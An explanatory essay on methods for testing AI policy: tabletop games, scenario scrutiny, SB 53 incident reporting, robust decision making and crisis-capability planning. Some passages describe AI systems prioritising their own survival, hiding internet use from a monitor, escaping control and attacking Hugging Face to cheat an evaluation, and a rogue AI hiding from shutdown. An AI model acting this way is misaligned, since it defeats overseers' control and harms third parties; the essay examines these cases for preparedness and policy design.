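The six groups that played Two Moonshots had to judge technical claims in both turns, first whether China could build AGI within 12 months, and then whether a US company had built it, as the company claimed. According to Predd and colleagues, participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their views on how much time was left depended on how they defined AGI. A facilitator who notices a disagreement about how much time is left should have participants write down their definitions. Otherwise they could spend the session arguing about China when they actually disagree about what AGI means.

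Shenk and colleagues ran the Viral Uplift scenario ten times. In it, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants' advice depended on whether they thought AI made existing biological threats worse or changed them fundamentally. They also had to consider what should trigger retaliation and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

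A European version shows how much a good second turn can add. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government has funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government can pressure the developer, but doing so means admitting its own mistake. In the second turn, pressure on that developer can no longer solve the problem, because a competing model with the same capabilities and few safeguards becomes available with open weights, which people can download and run on their own computers.

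An organizer can write a second turn the same way, by removing whatever the group is most likely to rely on in the first. For the shutdown order, that might be the provider's cooperation. The model could start out on the machines of a helpful domestic provider, and copies could then appear on those of a foreign provider that doesn't respond to calls.

### Longer games with opposing players

In the Day After format, all the participants advise the same president. They may disagree, but nobody is trying to make the plan fail. In some longer games, players instead represent rival governments and companies, and one player may represent the AI.

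| | Day After AGI | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours | Four to five hours, or about three for a short version | Three to four hours in one version, more than six in another |
| Players | 10–16, often on one committee | Usually four teams | About a dozen, each with a role |
| Where opposition comes from | The scenario | Other teams | Other players, including the AI |
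| What determines the next events | A prepared second turn | Players' moves, with cards and dice | Players' moves, the facilitator and dice |

A group of academics has been developing the game Intelligence Rising since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), teams typically represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A race usually develops between the companies, which emphasize safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying an AI system that would transform the world. Problems such as misinformation and bias appear well before AI becomes that powerful. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, says the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United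 States.

These patterns come from *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the experiences of facilitators of 43 games held from 2020 to 2024. Facilitators may remember dramatic endings better than dull ones, and some of them helped design the game. The designers also set out to simulate a race, so it isn't surprising that they usually got one. The military attacks are more interesting because they happen in only some games. If the facilitators had recorded what each government knew just before it attacked or held back, they could look for what led some governments to attack.

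RAND's method of collecting patterns leaves a better record. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* draws on seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger over AI. Notetakers used a standard template, and analysts then looked for recurring themes. One finding is that hostile messages succeed because their audiences already distrust the government and AI companies. But those audiences weren't playing, and the scenario already had China exploiting such grievances, so the games can show only that players found this explanation convincing. RAND's notetakers may also list a capability that nobody asked for if the discussion implied a need for it. Organizers who do this should mark those entries, because they are partly the notetaker's opinion.

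The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, created the third game. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a version that begins in January 2028, when a leading US company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Players represent the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the result of a contested action is uncertain.

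The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in one of these games. Adler explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that dice determined the AI's values at the start. Adler's AI wasn't evil, but it had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Using dice was a good idea, because a player who could choose the values might always make the AI evil, or never do so.

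### Two games with opposite endings

One player has described two AI Futures games with different assumptions about which government was cautious. In the first, the US government was much more competent, and more worried about AI, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and humanity won easily. In the second, China had the competent and worried government. It also refused to accept US dominance, and the AIs won easily.

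The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and international influence, so China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed a deal, it had nothing to offer the US government and the leading company, which were ahead and didn't care about the danger. It also couldn't win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States. China had little time as well, because the story began only about nine months before superintelligence. Another participant thought China could have done better by pushing harder for a deal early on.

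This is useful conditional reasoning, but the results are very weak evidence. If humanity won half of all games no matter which government was cautious, two games would still have different winners half the time by chance. The AIs' goals could also vary between games. In the second game, the AIs sought power within some ethical limits, and the companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehavior. The explanation is more valuable than who won, because analysts can check how much computing power each country controls without playing again.

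The second game also produced an insight that didn't depend on who won. When missiles destroyed many of the world's data centers, Taiwan's chip factories became more important. For example, if the world's stock of AI chips equals 30 months of production, one month's production adds about 3 percent to it. If missiles destroy two-thirds of the stock, a month's production adds 10 percent to what remains. A government planning for attacks on data centers should therefore consider protecting chip factories too.

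### What each design choice costs

Participants can play assigned roles or speak as themselves. RAND has done both. When it assigns roles, it asks for only light role-play, in which people represent the interests of an office without imitating anyone who has held it. Assigning roles lets officials criticize a policy without seeming disloyal, and it ensures that offices such as the treasury are represented. But a person who has never worked at the treasury will have to guess what it can do. If the exercise is meant to test whether a duty officer can reach the cloud provider at night, the real duty officer should take part.

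Some roles are too hard for one person to play realistically. In Adler's game, a single player represented everyone who works on AI safety, so people who disagree sharply had to act as one. Adler also points out that a human can't come up with plans as good as a superintelligence's. If the humans win, it may be because the AI's player ran out of ideas. A loss for the humans is somewhat more informative, because if a person can find a way around a defense in an afternoon, a smarter opponent probably could too, provided the facilitator judged the move fairly.

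Free discussion lets people suggest things the organizer never thought of. It also lets them avoid hard choices, as when the Robot Insurgency groups asked for all seven capabilities. Fixed rules can force them to choose. For example, an organizer could give participants a budget that covers three of the seven and ask them to agree on which to buy. But rules contain the designer's assumptions. If spending on safety always slows a company down under the rules, players can't discover a safety measure that doesn't.

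Someone also has to decide what happens after a move. In Robot Insurgency, the agents spread in the second turn no matter what participants advised in the first. This makes runs easy to compare, but participants never find out whether their advice would have worked. A facilitator with dice can respond to participants' moves, but the outcome then depends heavily on the facilitator's estimates. If a plan has four steps that must all succeed, it works about 24 percent of the time when the facilitator gives each step a 70 percent chance, and about 52 percent of the time when each step gets 85 percent. Few facilitators could say which estimate is better, so they should announce the odds before rolling and record them for readers to check.

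Some groups judge the ending themselves. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player describes a game in which people took a few months to shut down a rogue AI and unplug its servers around the world. By then, a very smart AI was hiding on a few other computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably win, so they counted the game as a loss. Their opinion is worth considering because they included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials, but the game didn't test it. Planners can still learn from the game that a shutdown taking months may be too slow, and they can work on that without settling who would have won.

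Language models can take over some of the judging. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, describes a system that responds to any move a player makes and introduces unexpected events. In the tool described in *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI*, one model lists possible outcomes of an action and gives each a weight. The tool then picks an outcome at random according to the weights, and another model works it into the story. This makes it cheaper to run many games and can leave a clear record of the odds. But if the model consistently overestimates how quickly governments act, running more games won't correct the error.

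The number of games to run depends on what the organizer wants to learn. One game is enough to discover that an official has no deputy, but showing that a cautious US government improves the outcome would take more. Suppose organizers ran four games with a cautious United States and four with a cautious China, and humanity won all of the first four and none of the others. If humanity had an even chance of winning every game, the probability of that exact result would be 1 in 256. But eight five-hour games with 12 players take 480 hours of people's time, compared with 24 for one two-hour session of the same size. For most organizers, that time is better spent finding and fixing faults.

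Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had tried hard to make a shorter version of Intelligence Rising and that it "just doesn't work". That may be true of a game in which rivalries need time to develop. But a player who had tried both a 90-minute game and an AI Futures game of more than six hours thought both had taught about the same amount. Longer sessions also exclude many of the busiest people, including ministers. A sensible compromise is a two-hour session to test a particular plan, or a longer game if the plan's success depends on how rivals react.

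The longer games can also leave little room for a narrow question. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a 2025 game in Warsaw for 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement. Moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode the players' efforts. This could be a real warning to the movement or a result of using a game about great powers. Organizers who want to compare campaign tactics would probably learn more from a scenario that begins with a decision about farming.

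### Signs that a session is going wrong

Participants sometimes reject the scenario's premise. An engineer might insist that no model could rent computers with stolen card details. The facilitator can write the objection on a board, ask the engineer to assume that the fraud worked this once, and return to the objection at the end. It may reveal a useful precaution, such as a way to stop this fraud that only one provider has. But if half the participants agree with the engineer, the scenario is probably flawed, and the organizer should have another one ready.

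A delay during an exercise can reveal a real problem. In the European exercises, participants had no agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A real cabinet might well do the same, so a facilitator who hurried them along would have hidden the problem.

Facilitators can also steer a group toward the answer they expect. This is a particular risk in RAND's format because the facilitator runs the meeting in character and participants see prepared options. If the group only chooses from those options, the organizer learns little about what the group would do without them. Asking participants to write down an option of their own before they see the list reduces this risk. The notetaker should also record which ideas came from the facilitator.

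Senior people can silence others without meaning to. For example, nine of 12 participants might privately write that they would isolate a data center, but only two speak in favor after a minister argues against it. Without the written answers, the notes would show only two supporters. The facilitator can collect written answers before each discussion and ask the most junior people to speak first. If the minister still dominates, speaking to them privately during the break may help.

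Another danger is losing people's attention, especially online. Gruetzemacher has found that players in online games tend to lose interest or start answering email. It can help to call on people by name or to give each of them a decision that nobody else can make.

Finally, lively discussions tend to run over, usually cutting into the end of the session, when participants review their first decisions. The facilitator should stop the second discussion on schedule even if the group hasn't agreed on its advice. The notetaker can record the disagreement, but nobody can reconstruct later what participants would have said in the review.

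## Testing one policy by following a scenario step by step

A tabletop exercise takes a dozen people and someone to run it, but an analyst can test a policy alone by writing a page or two about what would happen if a government adopted it. The AI Futures Project proposed a version of this in October 2025 and called it "scenario scrutiny". Someone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether each actor is doing what best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing.

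The stress tests described earlier look for circumstances in which a policy fails, whereas scenario scrutiny first requires only one scenario in which the policy succeeds. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for handling AGI can't meet even this standard.

### Weaknesses the test can expose

Writing out a scenario can show that some proposals have little content. Many people would support "democratic, multinational development of AGI", for example, but an author describing how it happens has to decide which countries vote, what they vote on and who owns the computers. If the author can't answer these questions, the proposal relied mostly on the appeal of the word "democratic".

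Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Retraining programs for workers displaced by AGI, for example, assume that these workers will move into new kinds of jobs, as workers displaced by past technologies did. In a scenario where AI can do all office work, office workers might retrain for manual jobs. The scenario's author then has to ask how long automated researchers would take to build robots that do those jobs too.

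Asking "what happens next?" is particularly useful when people treat a goal as an endpoint. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year before China. The writer Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what the United States would do with that year. It could sabotage Chinese projects, seek a worldwide ban on rival AGIs, license its own to China, or simply enjoy rapid growth until China catches up. Someone whose goal is to "win the race" could favor any of these very different policies.

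Asking about incentives exposes optimistic assumptions. Countries that sign an AI safety agreement were probably racing beforehand and may look for ways to cheat, so a scenario in which they all comply needs a reason for their compliance.

The AI Futures Project found an inconsistency in its own work this way. In its planned scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The group realized that neither country could confirm that the other had paused, because much of the technology for checking didn't exist yet. It added an earlier crash program to develop that technology, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the US program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. This also changed what the group wanted governments to do now.

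Real proposals have similar gaps. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's proposed framework for federal AI regulation. The most important duties in the framework, such as outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that nobody has developed yet. Anyone who tried to describe the first audit step by step would probably notice that these methods are missing.

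Finally, a policy can work and still miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, a US company has an AI system that speeds up its research 50-fold but may be misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company could lose control of the system if it keeps using it, but shutting it down means losing the lead. A law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but does little to resolve this dilemma. A supporter of the law could reply that the bigger danger is criminals misusing AI, in which case courts would still exist to make developers pay. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply, and the argument can then turn to which future is more plausible.

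### A worked example: reporting AI incidents

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), one kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Here is an invented story in which the duty helps:

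1. **Day 0.** Company A's coding agent exploits a flaw in a widely used monitoring program to hide that it is using the internet, which lets it finish tasks sooner.
2. **Day 3.** An engineer notices missing records, works out what the agent did and tells the safety team, since looking for such gaps is part of the job.
3. **Day 3.** The company's lawyers agree that this is a critical safety incident. They would rather keep it quiet, but several employees know, and the law protects whistleblowers.
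4. **Day 18.** The company files its report on the last day allowed, because it gains nothing by filing earlier.
5. **Day 21.** A state official realizes that other developers use the same monitoring program and forwards the report to the federal government.
6. **Day 25.** Federal officials warn Company B.
7. **Day 35.** Company B finishes a 10-day repair, during which it suspends its agents. It accepts the delay because an accident would cost more and no rival is close. Without the repair, one of its agents would have used the flaw to break into a hospital network on day 40.

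Even this favorable story reveals a weakness in steps 5 and 6. The law lets the office send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't require it to, and doesn't mention warning other developers. The office must also strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing. Officials will probably get into trouble for leaking a trade secret, but may not for failing to pass on a report. The office must publish an anonymized summary, but only once a year, starting in 2027. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post made the related point that every scenario includes assumptions about who may decide and who will comply without being forced to. This one assumes that someone will take responsibility for warning Company B.

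The next step is to change one condition at a time and find where the chain breaks:

| Changed condition | Breaks at | Why | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A spends 25 days unsure whether the agent or a software bug removed the records | Step 4 | If the 15 days start only when the company is sure, the report can arrive as late as day 43 | Start the clock at reasonable suspicion and accept incomplete reports |
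| Company A is abroad and does no business in California | Step 4 | California has little power to make it report | Agree with other governments to exchange reports |
| A rival is two months behind Company B | Step 7 | Suspending its agents for 10 days would cost Company B a sixth of its lead | Give someone the power to make all the leading developers stop for repairs |
| The agent escapes without deceiving anyone, and nobody is hurt | Step 3 | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury | Require reports of near misses |

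The first problem is fairly easy to fix. Companies could file early because the law already lets them amend a report when they learn more, but its definitions don't say what counts as "discovering" an incident. In the reverse of the foreign case, where Company B is in France, a warning could reach it only indirectly because the law doesn't list foreign governments among those who may receive reports.

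The rival, Company B, is a harder problem. It already has the information and chooses not to act on it, so no wording of a reporting duty would solve the problem. A power to order repairs would be a different and much more controversial policy, and it would need its own scenario.

Something close to the last case happened in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped human control and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Under California's definitions, this loss of control would count only if it had killed or injured someone. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack if the models had deceived its monitors, but lawyers could still be disputing that after 15 days. According to KQED, the attackers took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and Hugging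 Face disclosed the breach days before OpenAI explained its part in it. A report within 15 days would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it could have warned any later target.

It may also be unclear which companies have to report. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but developers don't always publish how many they used. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify in January 2026. If Company A were any other developer, outsiders might not know whether it had broken the law by staying silent.

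### Draft laws and hostile stories

Opponents of a bill can use the same method. In 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI bill, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute proposed "red teaming" legislation, which means playing the role of someone who wants to abuse the law. Chilson had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, and had seen how officials there used broadly worded laws.

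In the first of two stories in *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (Chilson, 2024), a security company sends out a faulty software update in 2030. The update does $400 million of damage, and one person suffers kidney damage when a home dialysis machine won't restart. A small subcontractor had checked the code with a tool built on a large developer's AI model. An ambitious prosecutor goes after the large developer, which is famous and rich. The bill sets a threshold of $500 million for some harms but also covers grave harms of "comparable severity", so the prosecutor argues that $400 million is close enough. The prosecutor also treats the accident itself as evidence that the developer didn't take reasonable care. Even a developer that expects to win in court may settle to avoid the expense.

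In the second story, nothing has gone wrong, but the officials in charge want to stop AI development. They investigate each developer's safety plan, demand more information and perhaps ask a court to halt work in the meantime.

These stories are useful because they point to particular words that legislators could change. But Chilson had opposed the bill from the start and chose the two scenarios that seemed most worrying. A supporter could write a story in which an AI model helps someone poison a water supply, doing $450 million of damage, and only the "comparable severity" clause lets the prosecutor act. Such stories show what the clause makes possible, but not how often prosecutors would use it well or badly. The governor vetoed the bill, so there are no real cases to compare.

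A sufficiently hostile author can write a story in which any policy fails, so the failure alone is a poor argument against the policy. Hostile stories should have to pass the same test as friendly ones, with a reason for each actor's behavior. Retelling the story without the policy also helps. If the result is just as bad, the story shows that the policy is insufficient, but not that it is harmful. Chilson's first story passes this check, because the prosecutor would have a weaker case without the bill.

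### How much one story can show

The AI Futures Project recognizes that one plausible success doesn't make a policy good. It compares the story to a builder's blueprint in a bid for a contract. The client can reasonably reject builders who have no blueprint, but shouldn't hire every builder who has one. The reporting duty succeeded in the story above partly because the accident happened on day 40. If it had happened on day 20, the warning would have come too late. It's hard to show within a story which details matter this much, or how confident the author is in each, so the author should mark them in notes. Authors can also gain false confidence by glossing over something they don't understand, and the AI Futures Project wants outside reviewers to look for such gaps. It thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring on one scenario, and recommends writing several.

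The test can be unfair to modest policies. A reporting duty probably wouldn't stop a reckless race between superpowers, but its supporters may never have said it would. The AI Futures Project suggests looking for a scenario in which the modest policy does matter, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the author had to change the expected future to reach it. For the reporting duty to matter, two companies had to share a flaw, an official had to forward the report, and the accident had to come after the warning. Suppose the chance of all this happening in a given year is 2 percent and the accident would cost $1 billion. The duty is then worth $20 million a year, even if it is useless in the worst scenario. If complying costs developers $5 million a year, the duty pays for itself as long as the chance is above 0.5 percent.

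Another objection is that governments often don't follow their incentives. A reader of the original post pointed to President Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls, and argued that a personal insult from Xi Jinping could change US policy without changing US interests. The AI Futures Project replied that it wasn't claiming governments always act in their own interests. The project sees it as a weakness if a plan works only when a major actor behaves irrationally, but it would accept a good argument that the actor probably will. This seems reasonable, and an author can go further by writing two versions of the crucial step. In the incident story, the official could forward the report promptly in one version, and bury it in the other to protect a company that the governor likes.

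### The plan the authors published

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that describes what it thinks should happen rather than what it predicts. In the scenario, AI companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. They move nearly all AI chips to data centers that both countries can inspect, and they make research public. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by someone who helped write the scenario, says the verification technology would take one or two years to prepare. For inspections to start in 2029, that work would have to begin in 2027 or 2028.

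According to the same summary, the authors chose to have the US government make only good choices, while other countries still follow their incentives. This is a sensible way to show what a good policy could achieve, but it doesn't test whether the United States would adopt the policy, which may be the hardest part. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept.

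Another critic asked what happens when the two countries disagree. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators accept this, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this leaves the countries with no procedure for settling disputes, even though each can destroy the other's new data centers. The critic also couldn't tell which of the wise decisions were predictions and which were hopes. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better structure. That may be true, but leaders would probably want to know how disputes would be settled before they gave a rival a way to cripple their economy.

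Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the scenario may have its events in the wrong order. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens before the deal with China, but Kokotajlo now thinks serious regulation within the United States would probably come first and make a deal easier to reach. By then, Kokotajlo had raised the estimated chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent after the Hugging Face attack, and had lowered from 30 to 20 percent the estimated chance that the United States simply races ahead.

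In the same interview, Kokotajlo described scenario scrutiny mainly as a test for ambitious plans, not the text of particular bills. That seems too modest, since following Company A through only a few pages of law turned up several faults. Kokotajlo also sees war games as a more demanding test, because someone has the job of breaking the plan. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their attack in a war game, and the player commanding the American side waited to the north with a fleet and badly damaged the Japanese one. The planners dismissed the result because they wrongly assumed the Americans didn't know about the attack, and Japan lost the battle in much the same way.

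## Comparing policies across many scenarios

Following one policy through one scenario can show where it fails, but a government usually has to choose between several policies, each of which will fail in some scenarios. A reporting duty that fails when Company B refuses to suspend its agents may still be the best option if the alternatives fail in the same situation and cost more. To find out, analysts have to test all the policies against the same scenarios.

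### Robust decision making

The best-known method for this is robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000. It has five steps:

1. List the goals, the policies that might achieve them and the uncertainties that the decision-maker can't control. Choose a model that links them, such as a computer simulation, a formula or a panel of experts.
2. Score each policy in each scenario.
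3. Find the conditions under which a policy fails.
4. Revise the policy, or add a new one, to deal with those conditions.
5. Repeat until further changes cost more than they are worth.

In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this running the analysis backward, because it starts with a plan and looks for futures in which the plan would fail. They give the example of a Southern California water agency that adopted a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND later tested the plan under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its plans. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than the original best estimate, which the agency counted as failure.

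The analysts then looked for what those cases had in common. Only three of the six uncertainties mattered, and only in combination: rain and snow fell by at least 10 percent, how much of it seeped into the ground dropped by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND tried a version of the plan in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. That alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose this version with some extra recycling and water storage, which left 25. Adopting every improvement on the list at once could have eliminated nearly all the failures, but would have been harder to carry out.

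### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering three ways to regulate the most capable AI models. It could wait, require licenses now, or prepare a licensing system and switch it on when a chosen warning sign appears. Experts score each policy from 0 to 100 in four futures. All the numbers are invented:

| Policy | Slow | Steady | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
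| Wait | 90 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| License now | 55 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| Prepare and act on a trigger | 75 | 70 | 65 | 50 | 50 |

"License now" has the best worst case. An official who wanted only to avoid disaster would choose it, but it costs a lot in the slow future, where it scores 35 points less than waiting. Regret measures this kind of loss:

regret = best score in the scenario − this policy's score

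| Policy | Slow | Steady | Fast and safe | Fast and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| License now | 35 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 35 |
| Prepare and act on a trigger | 15 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

"Prepare" has the smallest maximum regret. In any of the four futures, it would leave the government at most 15 points worse off than if it had known in advance which one was coming.

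Analysts can also set a minimum acceptable score and calculate the satisficing share:

satisficing share = scenarios in which the policy reaches the minimum ÷ all scenarios

The result depends heavily on the minimum score. If it is 55, "license now" passes in all four futures, "prepare" in three and "wait" in two. If it is 65, "license now" passes in none, while the other two policies pass in as many as before. The government should therefore choose the minimum before it sees the scores, so that no one can pick the number that makes a favorite policy win.

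None of these measures uses probabilities, but adding them can show what the disagreement is about. Let *p* be the probability of the slow future, and suppose the other three are equally likely. The average scores are then

wait: 90*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 50*p*

prepare: 75*p* + 61.7(1 − *p*) = 61.7 + 13.3*p*

"Wait" has a higher average than "prepare" only when *p* is more than about 59 percent. "License now" never has the highest average on this assumption. People who put the slow future at 10 percent and at 50 percent can therefore both support "prepare", and their dispute with those who want to wait comes down to whether the slow future is more than about 59 percent likely.

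The 59 percent break-even figure assumes that the other three futures are equally likely. Without that assumption, "wait" beats "prepare" when the probability of the slow future exceeds that of the fast and safe one plus 3⅓ times that of the fast and dangerous one. The steady future does not affect the comparison because both policies score 70 in it. Someone who gives the slow future 40 percent, the steady one 50 percent and each fast one 5 percent should therefore prefer to wait, even though 40 percent is well below the break-even figure. Analysts who publish a break-even probability should also state how they assumed the remaining probability was divided among the other futures.

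A real dispute in the US Congress narrowed in much the same way. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed a law that made the government bear part of the losses from very large attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated it would cost taxpayers money. Lempert's team at RAND ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertainties and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners.

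The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing. Lempert and colleagues found that assuming almost any other level of compensation would have reversed the agencies' conclusion, because the law reduced the number of uninsured owners whom Congress might compensate. Members could then debate how a future Congress would behave, a subject they knew something about. Congress renewed the law, and RAND believes its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though it is hard to know whether Congress would have done so anyway.

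### Exploring AI scenarios by computer

*Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), describes an early computer study of climate policy in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology and a combination of the two. They simulated an economy in which many different buyers chose their energy sources. They used data and theory to set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, then had a search algorithm select 1,611 combinations to represent the rest. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if buyers had different preferences and either the technology got cheaper as more people used it or buyers could learn about it by trying it.

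In AI policy, this kind of exploration is still mostly a proposal. A small invented model shows how it might work for the "prepare" policy. Suppose the policy succeeds if the government decides to act and then sets up its licensing office no later than the first serious accident. The accident comes 6, 12 or 18 months after the warning sign. The decision takes 1, 4 or 8 months, and setting up the office takes another 2, 6 or 10. The policy fails in 10 of the 27 combinations, and seven of those failures occur when the accident comes six months after the warning sign.

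The analyst can now revise the policy and run the model again:

| Version of the policy | Failures in 27 cases |
|---|---|
| Choose the warning sign only | 10 |
| Also pass the law beforehand, so that the decision takes 1 month | 6 |
| Also set up most of the office beforehand, so that the rest takes 2 months | 3 |
| Do both beforehand | 0 |

In this model, preparing the office helps more than preparing the law. If the ranges are realistic, that result would help a government that could afford only one. But the last line doesn't mean that the policy is safe, because the model assumes that the warning sign always appears before the accident. If the analyst adds a fourth uncertainty, whether the sign appears at all, every version fails whenever the sign doesn't appear. The next revision might include a few rules that apply without a warning.

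A computer could test a thousand values for each delay instead of three and locate the boundary between success and failure precisely. This would be useful if small differences in timing mattered, but it wouldn't reveal that the fourth uncertainty was missing.

### A pilot for AI crises

The most developed attempt to compare options for AI across a systematic set of scenarios relies on people's judgments, not a simulation. In August 2026, five members of an AI governance program run by Arcadia Impact tested which abilities a government would need in many different AI crises. Their paper, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), argues that governments prepare too narrowly when they rank risks by likelihood and impact. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate a disease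 like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

The team chose four classes of threat and wrote scenarios for every combination of answers to three questions about each, the method described earlier:

| Threat | Questions that define its eight scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself repeatedly? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorized to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
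| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorized to use the AI this way? Do only a few have the AI? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few have the AI? Does the AI act without human approval? |

When more than one story fitted a combination, the team usually kept the most severe one. Four sets of eight should make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

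The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off AI systems that are already in use, but had time to rate only 13. For each scenario, raters first decided whether the capability met a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales, writing down their reasons before the scores. The team chose coarse scales because a group of raters this small could produce a reliable ranking more easily than precise numbers.

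Timing also affects these ratings, since a shutdown may work on the first day of a crisis but not in the second week. Raters divided each scenario into stages and rated effectiveness at the earliest stage when the need existed, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could reach its target.

Finally, the team applied five decision rules to the ratings. Under each, a capability's score was the share of scenarios in which it met the rule:

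| Rule | The capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | it changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | it helps at least partly, nothing can replace it, and the scenario threatens humanity's survival |

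Two kinds of coordination, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues point out that if this result held up, a government could start on coordination before agreeing on how likely each threat is or how much risk to accept. They suggest choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis now, and checking which contacts with AI companies and allies would work in an emergency.

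The order was very different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilizing institutions fell to 0.04, or about one scenario in 28, while containing AI systems already in use rose to 0.32, or about nine in 28, the highest score under that rule. Mobilizing institutions helps a little in many crises, while containment is decisive in fewer. A government would probably want some of each, but the ratings can't be used to decide how much because they don't include costs.

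The agreement among the other four rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all require only partial help. A capability that helps a little in almost every scenario will therefore tend to do well under all of them. Only the decisive-only rule requires more than partial help, and only that rule changed the order. The ratings may also favor coordination because raters assumed that whatever must act on a capability's output would be in place. They may therefore have rated coordination as if there were already a working shutdown to coordinate.

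The pilot also uses "no-regret" more loosely than usual, since a capability could score well under that rule while significantly harming third parties or being useless in some scenarios. An official who wants actions that never backfire should look at the do-no-harm column, then check the individual scenarios for failures.

The team also judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities generally needed advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biology (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing health and security agencies could do more.

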